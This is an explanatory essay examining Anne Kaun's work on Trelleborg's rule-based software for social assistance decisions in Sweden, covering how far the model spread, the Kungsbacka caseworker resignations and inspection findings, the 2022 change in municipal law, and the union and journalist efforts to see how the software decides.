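# Anne Kaun on the spread of automated welfare decisions and professional resistance in Swedish municipalities

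## The Trelleborg model and how far it spread

In 2017 Trelleborg, a municipality of about 46,000 people in the far south of Sweden, became the first in the country to let software decide some applications for social assistance, the means-tested support of last resort that municipalities pay to people who cannot support themselves. Anne Kaun, professor of media and communication studies at Södertörn University in Stockholm, has written since 2019 about Trelleborg's system, the attempt to copy it elsewhere, and the efforts of a union and a journalist to find out how the software makes decisions. She became a Wallenberg Academy Fellow in 2021, and the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's short profile *Anne Kaun* describes her fellowship project. She set out to ask people who had received automated welfare decisions how they felt about them and whether the experience had changed their view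 of democracy.

Social assistance (*ekonomiskt bistånd*) covers all or part of the cost of rent, food, clothing, telephone and internet access. Recipients must reapply every month. A municipal caseworker, usually a trained social worker, investigates and decides each application, with discretion to judge the individual case within the law. Caseworkers have this discretion because the Social Services Act sets goals more than detailed rules, as Lupita Svensson, who teaches social work at Lund University, explains in *Tekniken är den enkla biten* ("Technology is the easy part", 2019). Akademikerförbundet SSR, a union that organises many social workers, paid for part of her study. Svensson adds that discretion shrinks as rules accumulate, as they have for social assistance. Much of the monthly work now consists of collecting the same few items, such as the rent and the number of jobs applied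 for, and running them through the same calculation. Some municipalities had given this work to finance assistants before they introduced any software.

The software, called robotic process automation (RPA), is fairly simple. It logs in to existing computer systems, ticks boxes, copies figures between systems and does sums, following steps that someone wrote in advance. It does not learn, and when it has no rule for a case, it stops and leaves the case to a person. Svensson carefully distinguishes RPA from artificial intelligence because the Swedish debate about one kept turning into a debate about the other.

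Kaun and Julia Velkova, then a media researcher at the University of Helsinki, wrote *Sweden*, a 2019 country chapter for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch. They take their definition of automated decision-making from the commentary on Swedish administrative law, which says that machines make the decision and nobody at the authority takes an active part. In decision support, the software calculates or proposes a result, and a person has to approve it and answer for it. On the usual reading of municipal law at the time, only decision support was legal.

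"The Trelleborg model" refers to a reorganisation as well as software. Arnelid (2021), in *Robothandläggare i socialtjänsten* ("Robot caseworkers in the social services"), describes how Trelleborg moved from what it called a social perspective, centred on care and the right to assistance, to a labour-market perspective, in which the main aim was to get applicants to support themselves. Online applications and RPA were meant to speed this up. But a municipality could copy the reorganisation without the software, or buy software without reorganising. "Introducing the Trelleborg model" could therefore mean either or both, which explains a fair amount of the confusion about how far the model spread.

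### One application, step by step

AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare*, a 2020 news story that Kaun did not write, describes how the system handles applications. First-time applicants meet a caseworker in person. They then reapply each month, and those who do so online enter their income and expenses in a form. The software compares these figures with the previous month's. It also retrieves details of the applicant's income, tax and any student loan from a database that pools records from seven agencies. It then applies its rules to approve or reject the application. If the applicant's situation has changed significantly since the previous month, the software passes the application to a caseworker instead.

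The figures and rules in this example are invented. A woman who lives alone has approved costs of 10,400 kronor a month, including 6,200 for rent. In March she earned 2,000 kronor from a few shifts in a shop, and a caseworker granted her the difference, 8,400. In April she applies online and reports the same rent and 2,100 kronor in wages. Her report is consistent with the agencies' data, and the rules allow a difference of 100 kronor from March, so the software grants her 8,300. In May her sister moves in and starts paying half the rent. The software has no rule for a new household, so it stops, and a caseworker has to find out what the sisters share.

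Deciding a case like the April one now takes less time. A Trelleborg official told AlgorithmWatch that decisions that used to take up to two days could now arrive in less than a minute. But in early 2020 the software fully processed only about one reapplication in three, and caseworkers handled the rest. The same official argued that every recipient still gets an individual assessment, because a caseworker meets each person at the start and someone checks anything new. That check covers only changes the software can detect, so the software would not stop for a change that left income, expenses and the agencies' data the same.

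Kaun's first description of the system was inaccurate about which applications were automated. In 2019 Kaun and Velkova wrote that the system automatically checked "new applications" against other databases and then issued a decision. They may have meant each month's new form, but most readers will have taken it to mean first-time applications. By 2021 Kaun had corrected this, explaining that caseworkers process every first application by hand and that automation applies to the monthly follow-ups. Even the corrected description overstates the software's share if two in three reapplications still ended up with a caseworker.

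### What happened to staff and recipients

Trelleborg became famous for its figures on caseworkers and benefit recipients. According to Kaun and Velkova, the municipality cut the number of caseworkers on these applications from 11 to 3. Kaun later added that 450 residents left social assistance in 2017, compared with about 168 five years earlier. Arnelid also gives the figure of 450, but describes them as people who went from benefits to work, and reports a saving of around five million kronor. Both figures come from officials responsible for the model.

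Kaun does not credit the software with this fall. She points out that the municipality and the journalists who covered it attributed the fall partly to a broader programme to get the long-term unemployed back into work. Her caution seems right to me, because software that compares this month's wages with last month's can pay people sooner but cannot find them a job. The comparison also covers only two years in a single municipality, with no similar place without the programme to compare it with.

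The cut from 11 to 3 counts the caseworkers on one task before and after a reorganisation, so it is also weak evidence of how much labour the software replaced. The software settled a third of the reapplications and no first applications, so it could hardly have done the work of eight caseworkers, although the online form and the automatic data checks presumably saved time on the other cases as well. Part of the cut came from relocating staff. Trelleborg's stated reason for using RPA was to move them from handling documents to meeting recipients in person.

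### Fourteen municipalities and one follower that nobody could find

In the same 2019 chapter, Kaun and Velkova wrote that Trelleborg was leading a pilot project to export its model to 14 more municipalities, and that automated welfare decisions of the Trelleborg kind had "multiplied in other cities in Sweden".

The pilot ran from 2016 to 2018 with money from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, and with the municipalities' own association as a partner. It began about a year before Trelleborg started using its software, so the 14 participants could not have been copying a working robot at the outset. Svensson reports that nine of them finished and that only a couple introduced digital decision-making during the project. In one municipality that adopted the model, more than half of the caseworkers left their jobs in protest.

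The second statement holds up less well, and Svensson's study is the best evidence against it, partly because of how she gathered that evidence. She originally planned to interview staff in municipalities with experience of automated social assistance, but when she contacted several where she had connections, none had any. She then checked the websites of all 290 Swedish municipalities by hand and found 86 with an online application for social assistance. She asked all 86 what software they used, and all of them replied.

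Sixteen used RPA. Only ten of these had used it for more than six months, and two of the remaining six were just switching it on as her report went to press in November 2019. Fifteen of the sixteen used it as decision support, so that a caseworker had to approve each grant and each refusal. One let the software decide. (Her remark that "a couple" of pilot municipalities introduced digital decision-making sits awkwardly with this. Either she used the term loosely there, or somebody had gone back to human approval by the time she counted.)

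Svensson regards the small number as a finding in itself, because people in the field, the media and even the union that commissioned her had believed that experience of automation was far more widespread. Kaun and Velkova shared that belief and wrote before there was an inventory to check it against. When the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation presented Kaun's 2021 fellowship, it still described "many municipalities" as introducing a model in which algorithms manage decisions on income support.

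By 2019 several municipalities had automated some part of social assistance. Nacka kommun's *Från tanke till robotfabrik* (2019) ("From idea to robot factory") describes how Nacka, outside Stockholm, launched digital and automated processes in social assistance and adult education between April 2017 and May 2018. Staff had a motto to the effect that if a human can do it, a robot can, which the municipality admits is only partly true. If "multiplied" refers to this sort of automation, Kaun and Velkova were early but not wrong. But their sentence is about automated decisions that municipal law forbade, and Svensson found one case of those.

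SKR, the Swedish Association of Local Authorities and Regions, did its own survey that autumn. Its figures, which Arnelid cites, were 17 municipalities with automated handling of social assistance at the end of 2019 and more than a hundred planning to begin. Seventeen and sixteen are close enough that the gap needs no elaborate explanation. Several municipalities were starting up in those very weeks. Svensson also sent her questions about RPA only to places with an online application, and she had two municipalities give her contradictory answers depending on whether a manager or somebody nearer the casework replied. (She went with the person nearer the casework.)

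AlgorithmWatch reports that, in the survey, 8% of municipalities used some form of automation, 40% planned to automate administrative work within a few years, and one, Trelleborg, used software to make decisions. Eight per cent of all 290 municipalities would be 23, not 17, so the percentage probably refers only to those that answered or includes automation outside social assistance. In both counts, Trelleborg is the only municipality that let software decide.

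One reason so few municipalities automated is that RPA needs structured digital data, so a municipality must have an online application before it can automate much. The National Board of Health and Welfare found that the share with one rose from 9% in 2017 to 29% in 2019, which still left about 70% with forms and manual handling. Svensson found that at least 60% of the municipalities with an online application depended on more than one supplier for the whole process. Where the application was not built into the case-management system, someone had to connect the two and decide where to hold sensitive information during the transfer. Only one municipality told applicants plainly that it automated the handling of their case.

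### How SKR promoted automation

SKR, which openly supported automation, helped Trelleborg spread its model. All 290 municipalities and 21 regions are members of SKR, which acts as their employers' organisation, adviser and lobby. *Automatiserad ärendehantering* ("Automated case handling"), SKR's guide for its members, presents the technology as a way to free time for "value-creating" work, and argues that people who can open a bank account on a phone at any hour will expect to deal with public authorities just as easily. Lindgren, in *Från blankett till robot* ("From form to robot"), attributes many municipalities' experiments with RPA to recommendations like these.

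Maria Arnelid spent three months at SKR's Stockholm office in late 2019 and early 2020, where she sat in on meetings and workshops and interviewed five employees. The centrepiece of SKR's work was a development project that took twelve municipalities at a time through four meetings. The stated aim was for them to take "the decisive step" and automate. SKR had hired two consultants from PwC to run the project. Both had previously been in charge of digitalisation in Trelleborg, and much of their material came from there, including a four-box diagram on which each municipality drew its current organisation and the one it wanted.

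At the meeting Arnelid describes, one consultant said he had heard a lot about what the municipalities were going to do and very little about how. At the end of the day, everyone rated their own commitment on a scale from 1 (waiting to see what happens) to 10 (a full ambassador for the cause). All but three said 10, and those three said 8 or 9. The meeting helps explain why a hundred municipalities were planning to automate while 17 had done so.

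Enthusiasm was more uneven elsewhere. So few people signed up for a workshop in southern Sweden in January 2020 that SKR's staff contacted nearby municipalities at the last minute to fill the room. About fifteen people came, from seven municipalities. A speaker whose municipality was well ahead with automation said that automating a whole process in one go had been madness in hindsight. Another participant replied that it had gone well for them. When somebody insisted that a social worker must stand behind each decision, an SKR employee answered that not every case suited automation but that the robot was "objectively fair". Another participant agreed that people already got different answers from different caseworkers, and the discussion moved on.

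SKR's staff described themselves to Arnelid as facilitators who brought municipalities together to learn from one another. She argues instead that they steered practice towards SKR's policy by choosing whose experience counted as a good example, and by returning to Trelleborg in particular, under the influence of what she calls a "utopia of automation". The choice of consultants makes her point hard to dismiss. However, her material comes from one organisation over a few months, and she did a small job for SKR in return for access, an interview that it published on its website. Her material also doesn't show how many municipalities automated because of SKR, and some, like Nacka, had started before the project she observed.

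The association also worked on the technical and legal conditions for automation. It helped build SSBTEK, a service that lets caseworkers retrieve information about an applicant from several state agencies and other organisations at once. AlgorithmWatch's description of Trelleborg's seven-agency database fits this service well. In June 2019 the association petitioned the government to let municipalities automate decisions, and in 2020 the government appointed an inquiry into how that could be done.

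### Adoption since 2020

Municipalities carried out at least some of their 2019 plans. The National Board of Health and Welfare, Socialstyrelsen, asks all municipalities every year whether they have at least one automated process in social assistance. The share that did was 40% in 2022, 41% in 2023 and 42% in 2024. It then rose to 53% in 2025 and fell to 46% in 2026, according to Socialstyrelsen's *E-hälsa och välfärdsteknik i kommunerna 2026* (2026). The 2026 figure is based on 254 municipalities that answered in February and March, so it corresponds to about 117 of them.

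These percentages are not directly comparable with Svensson's figures, because she counted municipalities where software calculated the assistance, while Socialstyrelsen counts any automated process, including routines for payments or invoices. Socialstyrelsen's *E-hälsa och välfärdsteknik i kommunerna 2025* (2025) reports that 31% had automated some part of case handling in social assistance that year and 31% some part of the administration, with some overlap. Thirty-one per cent is about 80 municipalities, which is substantial growth from 16 in 2019, even allowing for the looser wording of the question.

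The fall from 53% to 46% is harder to interpret. Socialstyrelsen warns that changes of a few percentage points can come from mistaken answers or from a new person filling in the form, and that only larger changes indicate a trend. After an eleven-point rise, this seven-point fall could mean that some municipalities switched systems off or that the 2025 figure was too high.

Socialstyrelsen does not count any of this as artificial intelligence. Its 2026 survey, the first to ask about AI at any length, expressly excluded RPA and other software that only follows fixed rules. In social services and municipal health care combined, 20% of municipalities had introduced some AI tool and another 28% were testing one or had partly introduced one. They mostly used these tools to look things up, take notes and edit text.

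Automated decisions in the strict sense remain uncommon. In 2026, 10% of municipalities had an automated process that included a decision function, which would be about 25 of those that answered. Socialstyrelsen describes this as unchanged from the year before, although its 2025 report gave 8%. The question covers all social services, so a municipality that automatically approves safety alarms for elderly people counts the same as one that automatically decides social assistance. Socialstyrelsen does not name the municipalities, so the figures do not show whether Trelleborg still runs its system.

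## The resignations in Kungsbacka

Kaun's published account of the resignations is one sentence in her 2019 chapter with Velkova. They wrote that more than half of the caseworkers in another municipality left their jobs in protest while it was introducing the Trelleborg model. They did not name the municipality or give the caseworkers' reasons. Elsewhere in the chapter, they wrote that municipal law did not allow automated decisions, so a municipality might have an uncertain legal basis for forcing caseworkers into other posts because software had taken over their work.

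The municipality was almost certainly Kungsbacka, on the west coast about 300 kilometres north of Trelleborg. AlgorithmWatch reported in a 2020 news story that 12 of the 16 caseworkers left in protest when the town introduced the model in 2018. Some later came back, but most of the twelve left for good. If "some" means at least two, Kungsbacka permanently lost between seven and ten of its sixteen caseworkers. "More than half" is therefore correct if it counts everyone who walked out, but may not be if it counts only those who never returned.

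The same figure has also been reported for the wrong town. In *Robotisering, hot eller möjlighet?* ("Robotisation, threat or opportunity?"), an opinion piece published in Socialpolitik on 2 January 2019, Claudette Skilving wrote that 12 of 16 caseworkers had resigned in Trelleborg. That is hard to reconcile with Kaun and Velkova's figures, which show only 11 caseworkers handling these applications in Trelleborg before the reorganisation. Skilving's piece links to a Swedish Radio item whose archive number is seventeen away from that of the radio report on Kungsbacka, so she probably meant Kungsbacka. The mistake makes the resignations look like a judgement on the software by people who had worked with it.

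### What the caseworkers objected to

Swedish Radio published its report on 8 January 2018, under a headline about social workers resigning as the robot took over their tasks. Arnelid quotes a caseworker from the report who feared that residents would not get the help they needed and found it hard to believe that a robot could make individual assessments. Four days later *Arbetsvärlden*, a magazine about working life, ran an article on resistance to Trelleborg's "success model". In Arnelid's summary, a majority of the caseworkers in Kungsbacka resigned when they heard that the municipality was going to automate.

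Inger Grahn, who represented the union SSR locally, later gave AlgorithmWatch a fuller explanation of the resignations. She said the automated part of the model might be unlawful, because the union knew of no algorithm that could take enough account of individual cases, such as children with special needs, to comply with the law. Caseworkers also objected to the reorganisation, which moved responsibility for social assistance from the social services department to the employment department. They thought they would no longer see the applicant's whole situation, since an office mainly trying to get a parent into work might not notice that the children were doing badly.

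The legal grievance concerned full automation, which Kungsbacka had still not introduced by early 2020. The municipality did not have the online application that such software depends on until April 2019, fifteen months after the radio report. The caseworkers who resigned around the beginning of 2018 were therefore reacting to a plan to automate and to what they knew of Trelleborg, not to a robot already at work, despite what the headline implied.

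The fear of automation could still have been sincere. Trelleborg was famous for its staff cuts, and anyone who expected their employer to copy them had a reason to look for another job before the software arrived. Grahn did not mention this motive, so it is only a guess. Lupita Svensson told AlgorithmWatch that many social workers see software that replaces them as a threat to their profession. In 2018, the congress of the union SSR decided to press for a scientific study of the Trelleborg model's effects because members were anxious about what automation would do to social work, as Svensson explains in the resulting report. In autumn 2018, Scaramuzzino (2019) surveyed a random sample of the union's members for *Socialarbetare om automatisering i socialt arbete* ("Social workers on automation in social work"). Svensson sums up the answers as fear and worry about where the profession was heading.

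But if the worry was so widespread, it can't by itself explain why three quarters of one office resigned. Neither Kaun and Velkova nor AlgorithmWatch reports a second walkout, although 16 or 17 municipalities, depending on the survey, had automated some of this work by the end of 2019. The obvious local cause is the reorganisation, which moved the caseworkers to a department with a different purpose and would have done so even without automation. A promise that a human would approve every decision would have removed most of the legal grievance but not Grahn's second one.

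This explanation has a difficulty too, because Trelleborg carried out the same kind of reorganisation and only Skilving reports a walkout there. Something else about Kungsbacka probably mattered, perhaps how managers presented the change or how content the staff were beforehand. Skilving describes a job that had filled up over decades with forms, bank statements and compulsory checks, until many caseworkers complained that they had little room left for social work, and many quit. In an office like that, even a small change might be enough to make staff resign.

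The reorganisation looks like the larger cause of the resignations, with the planned automation making the situation worse. The evidence is thin, however, because the only accounts of the motives come from one union representative and one caseworker on the radio. The other caseworkers who resigned may have had different reasons.

### What the inspectors found

Residents also complained about how Kungsbacka handled social assistance, and in 2018 some of their complaints reached the Health and Social Care Inspectorate (IVO), the state agency that supervises social services. On 23 January 2020, IVO (2020) issued a decision criticising the municipality on seven points. It addressed the decision to the board of local politicians responsible for upper-secondary schools and the labour market, because that board was now in charge of social assistance.

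During an inspection on 7 March 2019, the inspectors interviewed applicants and their representatives and reviewed thirteen selected case files. They also interviewed a unit manager in December 2019 and received five written statements from the board.

A decision is supposed to rest on an investigation, which is a written inquiry into a person's finances, needs and obstacles to work. Six of the thirteen files contained no investigation, and four more investigations were out of date. Six of the files concerned households with children, and the inspectors found nothing about the children's needs in any of them. Two files mentioned violence but had no record that anyone had asked about it, assessed the risk or offered support. In some cases the board never made a formal decision on an application, so the applicant had nothing to appeal.

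The routine the unit manager described explains some of these gaps. New applicants sent the form and supporting documents to the unit that made the decision, but usually did not meet the caseworker there. They did meet an employment officer from another unit, who looked into their ability to work but not their family, children or living conditions. The board added that it did not specifically investigate children's circumstances if the household needed help only briefly, or if the parents had not mentioned any particular needs. The caseworker would therefore mostly learn of a child's problems only if a parent raised them.

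This is close to what the caseworkers had predicted. It is also a weaker safeguard than Trelleborg's, where every new applicant met a caseworker in person.

Applicants told the inspectors that the municipality made the same demands of everyone and "punished" people who could not meet them by refusing assistance. They said that staff disregarded medical documents. Some had understood that a course on writing a CV and applying for assistance was compulsory, and felt forced to reveal personal details to the other participants. The decision does not give the number of people interviewed, and people who agree to talk to an inspector may well be the dissatisfied ones. But IVO's findings from the files supported their general complaint: several decisions lacked an individual assessment and reasons.

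One finding links the faults directly to the planned automation. A complainant had sent IVO a notice that the board had given to people already receiving assistance. The notice stated that it was vital to fill in every application correctly now that Kungsbacka had introduced the Trelleborg model. It added that once the electronic system was running, applications "that are not entirely correctly filled in will be refused outright", and that the board would assess all applications on the same terms.

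IVO objected that by law an authority must first help a person to complete an unclear application, and that social services must consider a request for assistance even if it is oral or the applicant will not use the form. The board was already answering questions about the notice in November 2018, at least four months before anyone in Kungsbacka could apply online. Software of this kind needs complete forms, and the municipality seems to have started demanding them before it had the software. The decision does not record how many applications, if any, the board refused for this reason. Even so, the notice is some evidence that the robot was relevant to what happened in Kungsbacka.

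### The board's defence

The board told IVO in November 2018 that its working model and guidelines did not depart from the Social Services Act. In June 2019 it argued that the guidelines followed from the legal principle of equal treatment. It also said that uniform assessment gave a high degree of legal certainty (*rättssäkerhet*), which roughly means that authorities apply the law predictably and in the same way to everyone. It denied that uniform assessment ruled out individual treatment. Most applicants went to a "planning week" with a group activity, and those who could not manage it were offered an adapted version. Three treatment specialists in the social services department coordinated help for people who needed special support.

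The argument about equal treatment should be taken seriously, because caseworkers do reach different decisions on similar cases and applicants can't choose a generous caseworker. But equal treatment requires knowing which cases are alike, and where a file held no investigation, the board had little basis for saying that one applicant's circumstances matched another's. IVO answered the argument with guidance from the National Board of Health and Welfare's handbook that social services should adapt support to the individual and not offer collective solutions meant to fit everybody.

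The board also sent the inspectors documents that they had not seen in March, although they had asked for everything. These included applicants' written consents to cooperation with other authorities, so some of what looked missing may only have been misfiled. The additional investigations helped the board less, because one concerned a young person's placement in care and another dated from April 2019, after the inspectors' visit.

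### How far the findings bear out the caseworkers' fears

Several of the fears came true, but human caseworkers made the decisions that IVO criticised. The inspectors were also not trying to measure the effect of the reorganisation. They reviewed thirteen files selected after complaints, which can show that serious faults existed but not how common they were, and they had no comparable files from before the change.

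The dates in the files even suggest that some of the trouble predated the new organisation. The four outdated investigations were from between 2009 and 2014. Unless those households had stopped receiving assistance for a time, the old organisation had not updated their investigations for at least three years before the new one took over.

The resignations may have caused some of the faults that the caseworkers had predicted. The board's statements and its quality report for 2018 describe staff turnover, mainly in the unit that decided applications. An office that loses most of its experienced caseworkers will fall behind on investigations, and their replacements will know less. Applicants told the inspectors that they had trouble reaching anyone, that staff lacked knowledge, and that some of them did not know who their caseworker was. The board sent every recipient a caseworker's contact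 details in March 2019, the month of the inspection.

Turnover is a poor explanation for the division of labour, however. In December 2019, nearly two years after the resignations, the manager described a normal routine in which one person met the applicant but did not ask about the children, and another made the decision without meeting the applicant. This routine is the strongest evidence in the caseworkers' favour. The missing investigations are weaker evidence, because an understaffed office could have failed to carry them out under either organisation.

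IVO gave the board until 1 April 2020 to explain what it had done or would do about the faults, and warned that it could order measures if they remained. The decision therefore documents the faults but not whether the board fixed them. By then the board had promised a new reception desk with more privacy, computers and help for people applying online, and a duty service that would answer within 48 hours.

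The reorganisation lasted, and papers for the board's meeting in September 2024 show that the board was still responsible for social assistance (Kungsbacka kommun, 2024). It had handled fewer cases so far that year than in 2019–2023, though the papers do not explain why. The municipality was also introducing a new case-management system for its employment work, partly to make case handling more coherent. Four departments, including employment and social services, had stepped up their cooperation so that no young people in Kungsbacka would fall between them. The caseworkers had warned of a similar risk in 2018.

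## The union's and a journalist's demands to see how the software decides

The caseworkers in Kungsbacka doubted that a municipality could legally let software decide, and under the 2018 law they were probably right. In July that year, a new clause in the Administrative Procedure Act allowed an authority to make decisions automatically. Kaun and Velkova explain that the clause covered state agencies but not municipalities.

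The difference comes from how municipalities make decisions. Formally, a committee of local politicians decides every application for social assistance. It cannot meet over each one, so it delegates the power, usually to an employee. Until 2022, the Local Government Act allowed it to delegate only to people. SOU (2021), the report of a government inquiry into municipal decision-making, explains that this act takes precedence wherever its rules differ from the Administrative Procedure Act. A municipality could therefore automate every step before the decision, but not the decision itself.

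According to AlgorithmWatch, only Trelleborg municipality and its lawyers thought that a committee could delegate decisions to software. In October 2018 Trelleborg's project leader gave Kaun a different defence, saying that the municipality did not make fully automated decisions. She argued that social assistance depends mainly on whether the applicant is available for work, that a civil servant judges this, and that every case has a named, formally accountable civil servant.

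Neither defence is convincing. Being available for work does not settle how much money a person gets in April, and the software could issue that decision without anyone reviewing it. Even SKR, Trelleborg's main ally, later conceded the point about delegation, writing in a circular to its members about a change in the law, *Automatiserat beslutsfattande och ny lag om proportionella val i kommuner och regioner* (2022), that municipalities had until then lacked legal support for automated decisions.

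The chair of the union SSR, Heike Erkers, and its chief economist, Simon Vinge, had already made a related objection in the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* on 18 January 2020. They argued that Trelleborg's robot was operating illegally because the municipality's own delegation rules did not cover it. This objection would have held even if the law had allowed delegation to software, because a committee must record who may decide what.

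Kaun and Velkova's doubt about the legal basis for forcing caseworkers into other jobs is harder to defend, because it applies only where software made the decisions. Software that only supported caseworkers' decisions was lawful and also saved work, so a municipality could have moved caseworkers because of the work saved, without any doubt about whether the software was legal.

### What the law has allowed since July 2022

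AlgorithmWatch reported that the government ordered an inquiry into the matter in January 2020. The government gives the date as 6 February 2020 in the bill it later put to parliament. The inquiry followed SKR's 2019 petition and reported in March 2021. The amended Local Government Act took effect on 1 July 2022, allowing committees to delegate decisions to "an automated decision function".

Software may not make decisions that nobody can appeal, decisions that a court can review only for their legality, or decisions on procurement. It also may not decide cases about systems in which residents choose between approved providers, a restriction that Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)* (2023) widened slightly from January 2024. These restrictions do not cover social assistance, because an applicant can appeal a refusal to an administrative court, which can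 replace the municipality's decision with its own.

The right to appeal matters because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to face a purely automated decision with legal effects, unless national law permits such decisions and provides suitable safeguards. The government considers the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on access to the file, correction and appeal to be sufficient safeguards. Lund University's law faculty pointed out that this view had been questioned.

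A system like Trelleborg's therefore became possible in principle, but the law doesn't list which cases are suitable. The government left that question to the municipalities and the courts, with some guidance. Automation can suit decisions that have clear rules for approval and rest only on information from the applicant, or perhaps also on data added with the applicant's consent. State agencies often let software approve the applications that meet the requirements and send the rest to a person. Refusals are harder to automate because an authority must normally give clear reasons that fit the individual case.

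The woman in the earlier invented example, who lived alone and earned 100 kronor more in April than in March, would fit this guidance fairly well. If she had a child, she might not, because SKR advised that automated decisions conflict with the Social Services Act's requirement to let children express their views on matters that concern them. On a strict reading, a person would have to decide every application from a family, although a municipality might argue that an unchanged monthly renewal raises no new question for the child.

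The guidance is inconsistent. The government mentioned cases that depend on a given condition, such as where a person lives or a certain distance, and seems to have meant that these are easier to automate. SKR's circular uses both examples as reasons against automation.

A committee remains responsible for the result of anything it delegates. It must check beforehand that the software can comply with the law, and keep staff who can take over cases the software cannot process. The government added that automation does not justify making demands on people that the law does not support. It cited an IVO decision of 23 January 2020, evidently the one that criticised Kungsbacka's notice to applicants.

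A new Social Services Act replaced the old one in 2025. It lets municipalities offer some services without first assessing the individual's needs. According to Köpings kommun's *Så arbetar vi utifrån nya socialtjänstlagen*, this does not apply to financial needs, so social assistance still always requires an individual assessment. The new act therefore does not make it easier for municipalities to automate social assistance decisions, and it leaves open whether comparing this month's figures with last month's can ever count as an individual assessment.

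### SSR's complaint to the Parliamentary Ombudsman

People disagreed about whether software may decide, and also about what a municipality has to reveal when it does. In June 2018 Vinge asked Trelleborg how its system worked and how the algorithm reached its decisions. He wanted "meaningful information" rather than the code. The phrase comes from the GDPR's rules on what people may learn about the logic behind automated decisions. SSR argued that someone with no knowledge of programming must be able to understand the answer.

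Vinge and the municipality then talked and met several times to discuss what "meaningful" might mean in practice. Trelleborg showed him a short film explaining the automation, and he then asked for screenshots of the program that caseworkers used to process applications. After almost a year without a reply, he complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman (JO) about the delay and about Trelleborg's failure to explain its decisions.

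*Sueing the Algorithm* dates his complaint to 2019, but Kaun later wrote 2018. The year 2019 is almost certainly right, since he complained after a process that began in June 2018 and included almost a year of waiting. AlgorithmWatch dates the complaint to September 2019.

After complaining, Vinge received some screenshots and a flow chart of the decision process. He told AlgorithmWatch that he still did not know which parameters led to a refusal or what went into the formula. Trelleborg replied that it had provided all the information anyone had asked for. Vinge had asked for screenshots, which makes the reply less evasive than it sounds. He had to guess which documents would explain a system he could not see, and he complained that nobody knew how much an authority had to share.

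Vinge's legal position was also weaker than his argument. The GDPR gives the right to meaningful information to the person whose data an organisation processes, but he was asking on behalf of a union, not about a decision on his own application. The Ombudsman can criticise an authority but cannot order it to write an explanation.

The complaint seems to have produced no result for a long time. SSR had still heard nothing from the Ombudsman by autumn 2020. Akademikerförbundet SSR's *Din kollega har blivit en algoritm* (2023) ("Your colleague has become an algorithm"), a guide for union representatives, discusses transparency at length but does not mention a ruling.

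One of the ombudsmen, Lennerbrant (2021), did comment on automated municipal decisions in general. In *Yttrande över betänkandet En väl fungerande ordning för val och beslutsfattande*, he supported letting municipalities make them, since state agencies already could. But he found the inquiry's guidance meagre because it named only two suitable types of case, both from SKR's petition, and did not properly explain why they were suitable. The petition had also listed applications for social assistance, and Lennerbrant wanted a fuller discussion of such examples. He also expected the government to consider an earlier inquiry's proposals on public insight into automated administration.

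### The source code and the data leak

In autumn 2019, Fredrik Ramel, a journalist at Swedish Radio, requested the software's source code under the Freedom of the Press Act, which gives everyone the right to see official documents unless a secrecy rule applies. He had also approached the Danish company that wrote the software, but it referred him back to Trelleborg as the owner.

Trelleborg refused, saying that the code was not an official document. When Ramel appealed, the municipality argued that the code was a trade secret. The case went to the administrative court of appeal in Gothenburg, according to *Tracking algorithms in the social welfare system* (Kaun, 2020). On 21 February 2020 the court ruled that Ramel should have the code. The company had written the software for Trelleborg's particular needs and no longer owned it, so it had no licensed product to protect. The court also found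 that releasing the code would not harm anyone.

The ruling was a clear victory, but it may not lead to the disclosure of many other systems, because its reasoning depends heavily on who owned the software. A municipality that licenses a standard product would have a better case for secrecy, because a supplier that sells the same program to fifty municipalities has an obvious commercial interest in hiding it from competitors.

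The code consisted of 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files. Some files seemed to contain rules that the system no longer used, and the code also interacted with other programs. AlgorithmWatch concluded that nobody could understand the rules with certainty without the data that the software worked on, although a patient reader could begin to sketch a general decision tree. Vinge concluded that having the code changed nothing.

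Releasing the code revealed a mistake unrelated to how the software decided. After the ruling, journalists at *Dagens Samhälle*, a weekly that covers local government, also requested the code. Trelleborg forwarded their request to the Danish company and passed on what it received without checking it for sensitive information. The files contained the names and personal identity numbers of about 250 people, and information about elderly people's care at home. The data had apparently been there since 2017.

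*Algorithm investigations* (2020), by the data journalism group J++, describes how the group found the leak while examining the system for AlgorithmWatch and the weekly *Dagens Samhälle*. It also lists a later *Dagens Samhälle* article about Trelleborg reporting the leak.

So the court was wrong to think that release would harm nobody, at least if it had in mind the same files the journalists received. But the leak is a poor argument for keeping such code secret. Subcontractors working on the system could already see the personal data, and might have kept that access without the requests. The municipality could have avoided the leak by keeping personal data out of the code or by screening the files before releasing them.

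### Why one request succeeded and the other did not

Ramel succeeded largely because he asked for an existing document. The law on public access covers documents an authority already holds, a court can order the authority to hand them over, and everyone can tell whether it has. Vinge asked Trelleborg to produce something new, and there was no agreed test of whether it had. His request was therefore much easier to frustrate, even though a good answer would have been more useful to most people.

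Suppose the software refuses a man's application because the agencies' data show a student loan of 5,000 kronor that he left off the form. A programmer with the source code might find the rule that compares the form with the data, unless old rules make it too hard to spot. The man needs only a sentence telling him that the municipality counted a loan he hadn't reported, so that he can correct the mistake or appeal. A union that wants to judge the whole system needs something different, such as a plain list of everything that makes the software refuse an application, reduce a payment or pass a case to a caseworker.

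Outsiders would still need the code, or a chance to test the software, to find out whether the municipality had left a rule out of a list like that or described it wrongly. Uppsala University's mathematics department told the government that the source code of such systems should be open so that the public could examine the algorithms behind decisions. Only a few people can use code to check an explanation, and everyone else depends on them to do it.

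### What SSR wants

SSR's 2018 congress wanted the effects of the Trelleborg model measured, but the study that SSR co-funded afterwards could not measure them. Svensson found no Swedish or foreign research on the effects of automated decision support in social assistance. Her own study covered how municipalities introduced automation and how staff described it, and she did not have time to include applicants.

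In 2021 SSR opposed the proposal to let municipalities automate decisions. Most organisations that responded, including the National Board of Health and Welfare, supported it or had no objection. SSR wanted further rules first, including a model for showing the logic of an algorithm clearly and a "black list" to settle when an authority had to be able to explain a decision. The government preferred to have the limits worked out case by case, as they already were for state agencies.

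SSR had more support on transparency, where the Ombudsman, the Uppsala mathematicians and a research centre on local government at Linköping University also saw a need for more insight into these systems. The government accepted that people might find it unclear which information an automated decision was based on. But it held that rules on documentation and transparency concerned the whole public sector and did not belong in this bill. Municipalities gained the power to automate decisions before anyone had settled what Vinge's "meaningful information" should contain.

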